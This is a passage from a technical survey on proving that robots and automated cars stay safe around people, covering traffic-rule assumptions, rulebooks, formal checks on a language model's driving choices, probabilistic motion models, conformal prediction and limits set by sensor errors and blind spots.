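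The lane changes matter most for an automated car. Koschi and Althoff assume that drivers who merge in front of it leave a safe distance, but a quarter of the recorded drivers did not by Esterle and colleagues' definition. Koschi and Althoff deliberately use the shortest distance that could count as safe, so probably fewer drivers would break their assumption. The recordings also come from merging sites, which are more crowded than most roads. Even so, drivers seem to break the assumption often enough that a car in dense traffic would regularly lose its guarantee temporarily.

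These rates depend on the formulas as well as on the drivers. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations of the safe distance than an earlier study because they included a one-second reaction time.

The evidence is thinner for pedestrians. Koschi and colleagues write that pedestrians "often disregard traffic rules" but give no rate, and they leave validating the rules and choosing their parameters to future studies. This is the biggest gap for the car in town, because almost all of its gain in speed comes from assuming that pedestrians stay on the pavement.

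### Duties that everyone accepts

If every vehicle on the road were automated, designers could give them all the same duties and would not have to guess which ones obey. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise to behave in a certain way as long as others keep their promises. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a set of these contracts that prevents collisions if everyone follows them.

Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, also prove that every car eventually reaches its destination. RSS offers no such proof of progress. Their cars move on a grid and follow one protocol:

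1. Cars take turns, starting with those furthest ahead.
2. Each car chooses the action it would like to take, using a ranked list of ten rules.
3. If a lane change would conflict with what other cars intend, the car that has gone longest without moving forward wins. Car numbers break ties.
4. No car may take an action that would leave it or any other car unable to brake safely to a stop.

The safety proof is also by induction. All cars start out able to brake safely, and every permitted action preserves that ability. The proof of progress uses the waiting rule, since a car that keeps losing conflicts will eventually have waited longest.

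Progress also requires sparse traffic, because cars can block each other around a loop of streets, each waiting for the one ahead. Cai and colleagues rule this out by requiring the number of cars, $N$, to satisfy $N < M - 1$, where $M$ is the number of grid points in the smallest loop, not counting junctions. If the smallest loop has 40 such points, the guarantee covers at most 38 cars, however large the network is.

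In 100 simulations on each of three maps, no cars collided. They also never blocked each other permanently, although there were more cars than the proof allows. But traffic was slow, and only 77%, 36% and 43% of cars on the three maps had reached their destinations by the end of the simulations.

The result holds only in a closed system where cars know each other's intentions without error, every junction has traffic lights, and no road has more than two lanes in one direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not cover pedestrians or cyclists. In terms of Π, the other drivers may follow only the protocol, and no human driver could exchange the messages it requires.

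### Ranking rules that conflict

A car sometimes can't obey every rule at once, for example when a fallen branch blocks its lane and the line beside it is solid. A *rulebook* handles such conflicts by ranking the rules, though some rules may have no ranking relative to each other. Each rule gives a plan a score, which is zero if the plan complies and grows with the severity of the violation. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule that A violates more severely than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less severely.

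Original rulebooks compare events after they have happened, when everyone's movements are known. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends them to planning. The violation that a plan $\tau$ will cause under rule $r$ is now uncertain, so the designer chooses a measure of its risk, $\rho_r$, such as the average or the worst case, and a tolerance, $\gamma_r$. Only risk above the tolerance counts:

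$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\; 0\}$$

Wongpiromsarn's example closely resembles the car in town. A car is travelling at 15 m/s, and a group of people is walking on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Most of them will stay there, but someone might trip into the road, and if the car slows, others might take that as an invitation to cross. The table compares four plans, using probabilities that Wongpiromsarn chose for illustration.

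| Plan | Chance of hitting someone | Speed at impact | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | Slight delay to traffic |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | – | Blocks traffic; uncomfortable |
| Keep speed and move over 1 metre | 0% | – | Leaves the centre of the lane |

Avoiding pedestrians ranks highest, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort. The best plan still depends on how the designer measures risk. If a 0.1% chance of a collision is acceptable, the car keeps going; otherwise it stops or moves over, depending on how far it may leave its lane. If the designer considers only the worst case and tolerates an impact at up to 14 m/s, the car slows down gently, even though this makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping its speed would.

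This lets a regulator see and dispute the choices behind a car's behaviour, but it does not make those choices safe. A car that accepted a 0.1% risk of hitting someone in each group and passed 100 groups a day would hit someone about every ten days. Moving over looks harmless partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn got the idea for the example from an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

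### Checking a language model's decisions

Formalised rules can also restrict planners that offer no guarantees of their own. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses them to check a large language model's driving decisions. The model receives a written description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". The software translates each action into temporal logic, adds the traffic rules, and computes every state the car could reach while obeying the combined formula and avoiding other road users. If at any point no such states remain, the software rejects the action and tries the next. If all the actions fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

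In one test, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The software rejected it because after 2.4 seconds, every position the car could have reached overlapped with the predicted position of the vehicle ahead. The second choice also failed. The third, to slow down in the same lane, was provably free of collisions over the planning horizon but illegal, because the car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which the rules forbid without a reason. The car therefore used its fail-safe plan and braked to a standstill.

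Lin and colleagues define legal safety more strictly than Koschi and Althoff do, requiring that the car not cause any violation of the traffic rules. The example shows that a car can reach a state from which it cannot meet this standard, which is the legal counterpart of an inevitable collision state.

Across 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the model's first three suggestions passed the safety check in 99.8% of cases on average. This is weak evidence of legal safety, because the check used the other vehicles' recorded movements instead of everything they might have done. Lin and colleagues also left the traffic rules out of this test because many of the human drivers in the recordings had broken them.

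### Where the law helps least

Some legal duties are too vague to remove much from Π. German law requires drivers to overtake at a "substantially higher speed" than the other vehicle, and Esterle and colleagues had to take a figure of 10 km/h from a court ruling about trucks. They also found no legal definition of dense traffic that an automated car could use, so they settled on eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. When software predicts other drivers, it is safest to use the loosest interpretation that a court might accept, because a stricter one would exclude people who are driving lawfully.

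Rules can also contradict each other. Where a slip road joins a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues point out that the law does not say which rule takes precedence when both apply. A cautious prediction has to include drivers who follow either rule.

Local custom can override even a precise rule. Wongpiromsarn describes a 65 mph highway where most people drive at 80. Software that assumes they obey the limit would be wrong about most of the traffic. Designers can raise the assumed speed to 80, but the prediction is then based on observed behaviour rather than the law.

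Traffic rules help least where people share a space without lanes or priorities. In Koschi and Althoff's maps, pavements have no direction of travel, and pedestrians may be anywhere on them. Removing illegal movements therefore doesn't shrink the predicted set for a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. The man at the kerb may lawfully turn round, stop suddenly or run along the pavement for his bus, and a delivery robot beside him has to allow for all of these movements. Traffic law doesn't narrow the prediction in a shopping centre either.

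## Using models of how people usually move

Traffic law permits almost every movement a person could physically make on a pavement, but people make some movements far more often than others. Someone walking towards a shop door usually keeps walking towards it. A *motion model* is a mathematical or learned description of such regularities. It gives each movement a probability, so a robot can plan for the likely ones and accept a small risk from the rest.

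The guarantee then changes from "safe for every policy in Π" to "safe with high probability":

$$\Pr\big(x_t \in S \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,T]\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability here is over what people do. The man at the kerb may sprint at the robot, and the robot may hit him if he does. The guarantee still holds if the total probability of such failures, over a period of length $T$, is at most the failure threshold δ. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the model's probabilities are right, especially for rare movements.

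### People who are heading somewhere

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a *noisily rational* model, in which people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goal. If a person is at $x$, the probability of action $u$ is

$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde u)}}$$

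$Q$ measures how well an action serves the goal. For someone walking to a known place, each action is a step, and $Q$ is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with that step. β sets how strongly people favour good actions. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

Suppose a woman is 5 metres from a door, and her next step is 1 metre forwards, backwards, left or right. Her route to the door is 5 metres long if she steps forwards, 6.1 metres if she steps sideways and 7 metres if she steps back. With β at 0.05, all four steps are about equally likely. With β at 10, the model predicts that she steps to the left about once in 59,000 steps, and backwards once in 485 million. That last figure comes from the shape of the formula rather than from observation, and people surely turn round more often than that, for example when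 they have forgotten their keys.

Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a measure of confidence in the model and update it as the robot watches the person. The robot keeps a probability $b_t(\beta)$ for each possible value and revises it after every movement $u_t$ using Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta)\; b_t(\beta)$$

If the β values 0.05 and 10 start out equally probable, one step towards the door raises the probability of 10 to 79%. If the woman then steps sideways, perhaps to avoid a puddle, that probability falls to 0.02%. The robot's predictions then spread out in every direction, so it keeps further away from her. The real system uses about ten values of β and gives older observations less weight, which lets confidence recover.

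The planner rejects any position where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It also allows for the furthest the robot could drift from its planned path.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated four-rotor drone. In one set-up, the walkers went round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10 came closer to people and took longer to reach their goal. When people headed for a destination the model did not include, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated its confidence was several seconds faster.

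The 1% limit applies to each moment of a plan, and Fisac and colleagues use the risk at the riskiest moment as their estimate for the whole plan. If a plan has 20 moments with a 1% risk each, the total risk could be anything from 1% to 20%. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. This is reasonable engineering, but it doesn't prove that the risk of a collision over the whole plan stays within 1%. The model also assumes that people ignore the robot, and the test couldn't check this assumption because recorded walkers can't react to a simulated drone.

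### Drivers who respond to each other

A car merging into a roundabout needs other drivers to react to it. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, treat each encounter as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader chooses a course on the expectation that the follower will adapt to it. If the human is the follower, the probability of their course $u_H$ depends on the robot's course $u_R$:

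$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R; \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,\,u_H,\,u_R)}$$

The score $R_H$ combines speed, comfort, progress, staying on course and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. If the human leads, the formula uses the robot's best response to $u_H$ in place of $u_R$.

The robot uses this model to shrink the Hamilton-Jacobi game against a worst-case human:

1. It compares the other driver's last two seconds with the model, and updates the probabilities of each role and each value of β.
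2. It discards every future course with a probability of 0.001 or less.
3. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the courses that remain.
4. It looks up the solution of the game for a driver with those limits. If the car reaches the edge of the resulting unsafe set, a safety controller overrides the planner.

If the driver fits neither role, low values of β become most probable and all courses become about equally likely. The limits then widen until the robot guards against everything the other car can physically do.

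Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters with each of three kinds of driver in two settings. The table shows the override rate, which is how often the safety controller took over.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full worst case | Roundabout, with the model | Motorway, full worst case | Motorway, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
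| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

As its designers intended, the model removed most of the unnecessary interventions around drivers who fitted it and almost none around other drivers. No cars collided in the 120 encounters, but this is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 2.5%, so the results are better evidence of efficiency than of safety.

The car needed to track its confidence in the model to avoid collisions. When Tian and colleagues removed β, leaving the car to update only its estimate of the driver's role, it collided in 25% of encounters with the driver who ignored it. When they kept β but used a model in which people don't react to the car, there were no collisions, but the override rate around cooperative drivers rose to 24.7, about the same as in the full worst case.

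They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. The drivers entered the smaller unsafe set less often than the full one, but some still entered it. Human drivers evidently accept positions that even the less cautious monitor treats as unsafe.

This method does not provide a δ. The cut-off of 0.001 applies to each course separately, so if the robot discarded 200 courses with a probability of 0.0009 each, there would be an 18% chance that the driver takes a course it has ignored. The switch to the worst case can also come too late. A driver may slow down as if to give way and then accelerate. By the time the robot widens its limits, it may already be inside the larger unsafe set, where no manoeuvre is certain to avoid a crash. Legal safety has the same problem when a pedestrian suddenly breaks a rule.

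### Setting the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* avoids assuming any formula for human behaviour. It takes an existing predictor, measures how wrong it has been, and adds a margin to match. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, describe the common *split* version, which measures errors on data that the predictor was not trained on. For a robot, it could work as follows. Engineers collect $n$ recorded walks, find the predictor's largest error on each walk, and sort these errors by size. They then choose the error at position

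$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 walks and a δ of 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If the robot draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position, the next person will stay inside the circles with a probability of at least 90%. This is true even if the predictor is poor, because larger errors lead to larger circles.

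The method requires the new walk and the recorded ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. Walks recorded in an office and a new walk in a playground are not exchangeable.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, apply a related technique to the safety condition itself. Let $h = d^2 - 1$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between robot and person, so that $h$ is positive when they are more than 1 metre apart. Leaving out a small allowance for the time between control updates, the robot stays safe if

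$$B = \dot h + h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The robot may approach quickly from far away, but it must approach more slowly as the gap shrinks.

$B$ depends on the person's next movement, so the robot can calculate only a predicted value, $\hat B$. It therefore requires $\hat B \ge \lambda + \varepsilon$. The margin $\lambda$ comes from data. It is the smallest value for which the average amount by which prediction errors exceed it stays below a target, α. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. It shows that a failure threshold of δ requires

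$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{\delta}$$

plus a correction if the new data differ from the old. With α and δ both at 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is 1. If δ falls to 0.001, $\varepsilon$ rises to 10, and the robot would have to back away from anyone within 3 metres, where $h$ is at most 8. A smaller α would reduce $\varepsilon$, but it would increase $\lambda$ and require more data.

Gonzales and colleagues trained their motion model on recordings of pedestrians with no robots present. They then simulated encounters with a robot, calculated the right margin for each situation, and trained a small neural network to adjust the margin as the robot moves. The table shows the results of 500 simulated runs through crowds with each controller.

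| Controller | Collisions | Safety violations | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin gave by far the best balance, but its violation rate was 53.2%, despite a target of 99% safety. This is partly because the theorem covers only a single time step of a tenth of a second, while the paper's test with one pedestrian lasted 80 steps. If each step carried an independent 1% risk, every step would meet the target, but 55% of runs would include a violation. Gonzales and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot fell slightly short of the 99% target because the neural network's margins are imperfect, and that the method will perform worse if people behave differently from those in the training data.

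### From a failure threshold to hours of driving

A δ of 0.01 permits a violation every 10 seconds on average if it applies to each tenth of a second, and every 17 minutes if it applies to each 10-second period. The next table uses 10-second periods. Its third column is for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day.

| δ per 10 seconds | Average time between violations | Violations in the fleet | Samples needed for split conformal prediction |
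|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17 minutes | 36,000 a day | 99 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 hours | 3,600 a day | 999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 28 hours | 360 a day | 9,999 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 28,000 hours | one every 3 days | about 10 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 280,000 hours | one every 4 weeks | about 100 million |

The last column follows from the formula for $k$. With $n$ recorded errors, $k$ can't be larger than $n$, so

$$(n+1)(1-\delta) \le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

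With fewer samples, the circle is infinitely large, as Pasche and colleagues point out. The guarantee is then true and useless.

Cheng, Murray and Burdick argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that safety-critical robots need a δ of about 10⁻⁸, since human drivers are already below 10⁻⁷. The smallest δ they found in use was 0.001 for Gaussian models, which assume that deviations follow a bell curve; 0.01 for noisily rational models; and 0.05 for *quantile regression*, which learns a region containing a chosen share of paths. These values are all at least 100,000 times the target.

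### A test on German motorways

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the models could reach lower thresholds. They used highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They cut these into 10-second trajectories and gave each model the first 2 seconds, along with the positions and speeds of surrounding cars. Each model had to produce a region that the car would leave with probability δ.

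They made the task much easier than real driving in three ways. For every test case, the training data contained cars in similar surroundings that had stayed within 2 feet (0.6 metres) of the same path for the first 2 seconds, so no test situation was unfamiliar. They also gave the models the lane each car would end up in. And they counted an error only if it occurred within a 2-second window, because a real car would replan before later errors mattered.

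The Gaussian model was fairly accurate for a δ of 0.01 or more. At smaller values, it was often wrong about rare events by several orders of magnitude. Combining up to four Gaussians did not help at low δ. In this test the noisily rational model reduces to a Gaussian, so it has the same errors.

More data wouldn't fix this problem, because the shape of the curve is wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed this with artificial data whose true distribution they knew. When the data departed unevenly from a bell curve, violations at low δ were more than ten times as frequent as the model predicted, and adding training data made no difference.

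Even an accurate Gaussian region would be hard to use. At a δ of about 10⁻⁷, the region around a car spread into the neighbouring lanes, leaving other cars little room to drive alongside.

Quantile regression assumes no particular curve, and it did better than the Gaussian model for a δ above 0.1. Below that, its accuracy fell quickly, because very few recorded cars lie outside the region when δ is small. More data does help here, but keeping the model accurate at a δ ten times smaller took ten times as much data. If this trend continued, a δ of 10⁻⁸ would require data from trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

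This is a long extrapolation, and a different dataset could give a different total. The proportionality is on firmer ground, since it agrees with a theoretical lower bound on the number of samples $N$ that any such method needs:

$$N = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{D}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $D$ measures how flexible the model is, and Ω means "at least some constant times". A better algorithm might improve the constant, but it can't remove the factor of 1/δ.

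Cheng and colleagues also tried *scenario optimisation*, which draws a region around every observed path and calculates how likely the next path is to leave it. With 40,000 trajectories from matching situations, it lowered δ only to about 10⁻⁴. If the number of trajectories needed grows in proportion to 1/δ, reaching 10⁻⁸ would take 400 million matching trajectories. At 30 m/s each one covers 300 metres, so together they would cover 120 million kilometres in one type of situation.

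Generative models, which produce random examples of what a person might do next, are also slow. At 0.05 seconds per example, the 100 million examples needed to check a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would take about two months. Faster computers can shorten the time, but the examples would still be only as realistic as the training data.

### Violations, crashes and more data

The strongest objection to the 10⁻⁸ target is that it compares two different events. The figure for human drivers comes from crash data, whereas the motorway test counts every car that leaves its predicted region, even if nobody is nearby. In the crowd simulations of Gonzales and colleagues, the violation rate was 18 times the collision rate. If only one violation in 1,000 led to a crash, a δ of 10⁻⁵ for violations would mean 10⁻⁸ for crashes. But that ratio would need its own evidence, and the rarest violations may be the most dangerous,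 such as when someone leaves the predicted region by running in front of a car.

Frequent replanning is a weaker objection, because the test already ignored errors outside the 2-second window.

A large operator could collect the minimum number of samples needed for split conformal prediction. The fleet in the table covers 3.6 million ten-second periods a day, so it could collect 100 million samples in four weeks, and more if it also recorded the people around each car.

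However, that minimum is not quite enough, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of samples that engineers might have collected. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of the failure probability for a single set, which implies that with the minimum number of samples, there is a 37% chance that the robot's true failure probability is above δ. To be 95% sure of staying below 10⁻⁸, engineers need about 300 million samples.

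A bigger problem is that data from 100 million encounters with pedestrians would probably include somebody sprinting into the road. With the minimum number of samples, the circle's radius is the largest error in the whole collection, so the car would have to leave enough room for a sprint around every pedestrian. That is nearly the worst-case rule that made it crawl past busy pavements. Better data can show how often people do dangerous things, but a car that allows for those things would still have to drive slowly.

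The car could use large circles only where people are likely to run, such as near playgrounds. That requires enough samples from each kind of place, and a guarantee about the average encounter is no longer enough. With a δ of 0.001, a robot could fail in every encounter with a running child and still meet the guarantee, if no more than one in 1,000 encounters involved one. Pasche and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual situation is generally impossible without further assumptions.

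### Extrapolating to rare events

Engineers who build flood defences also need to plan for events rarer than any on record. They use *extreme value theory*, which describes how the largest values in a dataset thin out. Pasche and colleagues apply it to prediction errors. Above a high threshold $u$, they approximate the probability that an error $s$ exceeds $y$ by

$$\Pr(s > y) \approx \Pr(s > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

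They estimate ξ and σ from the largest 5% of errors, then extend the curve beyond the data, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

In simulations with between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, the method gave finite margins for thresholds down to 10⁻⁵, where ordinary conformal prediction would need 99,999 samples. The most cautious version met its target in almost every case, but fell slightly short at 10⁻⁵ with a realistic predictor. With only 1,000 samples, the calculation often failed to produce an answer. The method also worked on 38 years of daily flow forecasts for the river Aare in Bern.

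The method is unlikely to work as well for pedestrians, because it assumes that extreme errors continue the pattern of moderately large ones. This is plausible for a river, where a great flood has the same causes as a small one, only stronger. But a pedestrian who chases a ball into the road is doing something different from one who drifts slightly off course, so we can learn little about the first from careful measurements of the second. The guarantee is also weaker in principle. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes its coverage as asymptotic, meaning that it holds exactly only as the amount of data grows without limit, and only under certain assumptions.

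Researchers working on learned predictors have also turned to rare events, but they use "rare" much more loosely. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports large gains on the worst 1–5% of cases, using highD among other datasets. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) improves forecasts mainly in the worst tenth of cases, where the gain is 9 to 19 times the average. These improvements should prevent some real errors, but even the worst 1% of cases are a million times as common as an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. *SAIL* (2026) finds that predictors still become much less accurate in rare, dangerous situations, and that researchers haven't agreed on which situations count as rare.

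### When the robot changes what people do

All these statistical methods assume that people will go on behaving as they did in the data. The robot's own behavior can break this assumption. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a slow, cautious car, find that the predictions are accurate, and reduce the car's safety margins. The car now drives faster and closer to pedestrians, who react differently from those in the recordings.

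Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the margin gradually. After each round of driving, they calculate the conformal radius $q$ for the old policy and add an allowance for how much people might react to the new one:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q + L\,\|\pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}}\|$$

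The last factor is the largest change in the robot's commands, and $L$ is the most that people's positions can shift for each unit of change. In a simulation with six quadcopters, one began with a margin of 8 metres. The margin calculated from the first round of data was only about 1.3 metres, but the method reduced the margin only to 3.8 metres and collected new data before reducing it further. After five rounds the margin was about 1 metre.

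In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the target was to predict the pedestrian's path correctly in 90% of runs. With conformal prediction calibrated only once, at the start, the share of correct runs fell to almost zero, while the gradual method stayed on target. The gap was so large partly because the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car and the researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this. Many of the errors were therefore probably in a safe direction.

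The proof requires a known value of $L$, the limit on how strongly people react, which is one more assumption about human behaviour. The proof also uses a statistical correction that is modest at 90% but enormous at low thresholds. For a δ of 10⁻⁸, at the 95% confidence the researchers chose, each round would need about 15 quadrillion runs.

Related methods make the same trade-off in other ways. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) recalibrates on simulated people who react to the robot's latest plan, so its margins depend on how realistic the simulated reactions are. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods in simulations with two or three agents.

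A robot can also use people's reactions, as drivers do when they edge forward at a junction to be let in. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) combines a predictor that takes the robot's plan into account with a game against a worst-case human, who may do anything that is reasonably likely according to the predictor. In 1,000 simulated trials, a human arm and a robot arm reached for objects on the same table. The robot collided in 1.9% of trials, compared with 1.4% for a policy that guarded against every possible movement, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot finished in 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds under the more cautious policy.

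The worst-case policy also had collisions, probably because the researchers could only approximate the solution to such a large game. Its 1.4% is a measured result, and the theory of worst-case games does not guarantee it.

### Keeping a worst-case check underneath

A robot can use its model of how people move only to choose an efficient path, and rely on a worst-case check for safety, such as the stored braking manoeuvre of Liu and colleagues. If the model is wrong, the robot loses time but remains safe, so safety does not depend on the model being accurate for probabilities as low as 10⁻⁸.

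Engineers often reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If two sensors each miss a person once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million times. Cheng and colleagues point out that this reasoning may work for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. Two models trained on ordinary pedestrians are both likely to be wrong about the same unusual one, so adding a second motion model would help much less than this calculation suggests.

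A worst-case check is practical in most places for a delivery robot moving at 1 m/s, since it can stop within about a metre. The same check would slow a car that passes people 2 metres away from 13 m/s to 1.2 m/s. For such cases Cheng and colleagues propose assume-guarantee contracts, for example that a driver who appears to give way must not then speed up. Learned models would predict what people do within the contract, and the contract would rule out behaviour too rare to measure from data. The guarantee would then depend on people keeping to the contract, but drivers often break existing rules on safe distances.

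## Allowing for sensor errors and blocked views

A robot can only brake for people it knows about. If its sensors miss a child, no reachable set for her enters the calculation, and the robot may drive into her while following a correct proof. Every guarantee about human behaviour therefore also makes assumptions about perception:

- The robot detects people out to a known distance.
- The error in each measured position is no larger than a known amount.
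- When the robot acts on a measurement, the measurement is no older than a known delay.
- The robot misses nobody within range.

### Why a missed person is different from an error

As in the theorems of Mitsch and colleagues, a robot can allow for errors and delays by keeping a longer distance. Let $D$ be the distance the robot would need with perfect sensors, $e$ the largest position error and $\tau$ the longest delay. A person with top speed $V$ may have come $V\tau$ closer since the measurement, so the measured distance $\hat d$ must satisfy

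$$\hat d > D + e + V\tau$$

The delivery robot needed 1.9 metres with a position error of up to 0.2 metres. Adding a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds raises that distance to 2.0 metres, and the sensors must detect everyone within it.

The same kind of error can have a much larger effect on a car. In the worst-case example, a car passing someone 2 metres from its path had to slow to 1.2 m/s. If the measured position may be off by half a metre, the person could be only 1.5 metres away and could reach the path in half a second. The car needs that long just to react, so it would have to stand still.

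No value of $e$ covers a missed person, because the robot applies the inequality only to people it has detected. Engineers can instead estimate how often misses occur. If the probability of a dangerous miss in some period is $p$, and the guarantee for detected people fails with probability at most $\delta$, the total risk is at most $\delta + p$. If $\delta$ is 10⁻⁸ and $p$ is 10⁻⁴, the total is about 10⁻⁴, so a better model of human movement would hardly help. A second sensor would not always help either, since a parked van blocks both a camera and a laser scanner.

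### Measured limits on a neural network's errors

Driverless cars usually rely on neural networks to interpret their sensor data, and no data sheet lists a neural network's largest error. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign uses a *perception contract*, which states how far the network's output may be from the truth under given conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, the group starts with a controller that is safe with perfect perception, then works out how much error the real perception system introduces. The group proves that the vehicle is safe as long as the error stays within the contract's limits.

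Mitra offers a separate, statistical guarantee that the network stays within those limits. The proof therefore depends on a measurement, which may not apply in fog or glare that the tests did not include.

The group proved the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft. In both tasks, the lane or runway is known to exist, and the vehicle has to estimate where it is. Finding a pedestrian is harder because there may not be one. Boeing, which works with the group, also wants a guarantee that the runway is free of obstacles, which is closer to the pedestrian problem. But the improvement its AI chief technologist reported from simulations was in lining up the aircraft.

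### Obstacles in uncertain places

Some sensor errors have no firm upper limit, only a range of more and less likely values. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, handle such errors with *shadows*. An ε-shadow of an obstacle $O$ is a region $X$ that contains the whole obstacle with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr(O \subset X) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

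They model obstacles as solids with flat faces and assume the errors in each face's position and angle follow a bell curve. They prove that if the robot never enters any obstacle's shadow, its probability of ever hitting anything is at most the sum of the shadows' ε values.

To check a route, the program enlarges each obstacle's shadow until it almost touches the route, which gives the smallest possible ε for that obstacle. It then adds up these values. Distant obstacles can have huge shadows, so they add almost nothing to the total. In one test, the method certified a route with a collision probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, although the same route failed when every obstacle had to have the same ε. The calculation took six collision checks per obstacle. At that collision rate, random simulation would take about 45,000 runs to produce one collision.

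A robot that changes its route as new observations arrive needs a stricter definition of safety than a limit on average risk. Suppose the limit is ε, and the robot tosses a coin, then takes a route with a risk of 1.5ε for heads and 0.5ε for tails. Its average risk is ε, but half the time it takes a route known to exceed the limit. Axelrod and colleagues rule this out by requiring the total risk over the robot's lifetime to stay below ε for every possible sequence of observations.

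Their theorem covers stationary obstacles that the robot has detected. It doesn't cover a person the robot has missed, because the calculation includes no shadow for that person.

### Treating hidden space as occupied

A robot can allow for people it cannot see if it can identify which areas are hidden from its sensors. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) takes this approach. The robot has no map and sees only part of its surroundings, so the navigation method allows for someone coming out of the unseen part at any moment. The paper defines a *braking inevitable collision state* as one from which the robot will hit something before it comes to rest, however it brakes. It proves that the method always avoids such states, which makes the robot passively safe.

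A robot heading straight for a blind corner must meet the condition Mitsch and colleagues used, with the distance to the corner in place of the distance to a person. Ignoring reaction time, a delivery robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and allows for people walking at 1 m/s may travel at up to 0.73 m/s when it is 1 metre from the corner. The robot only has to recognise that its view ends at the corner, which is usually easier than detecting someone behind it.

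### A child behind a parked car

The same reasoning is much more restrictive for a car. Suppose a car is driving past a row of parked vehicles, and a child may run out between any two of them at 3 m/s. She becomes visible 1.5 metres from the car's path, so she reaches it half a second later. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it has 0.3 seconds to brake, in which it can lose 2.1 m/s. To be certain of being at rest before she reaches its path, it can therefore go no faster than

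$$v = 7 \times \left(\frac{1.5}{3} - 0.2\right) = 2.1 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 5 mph. The table shows what happens at higher speeds.

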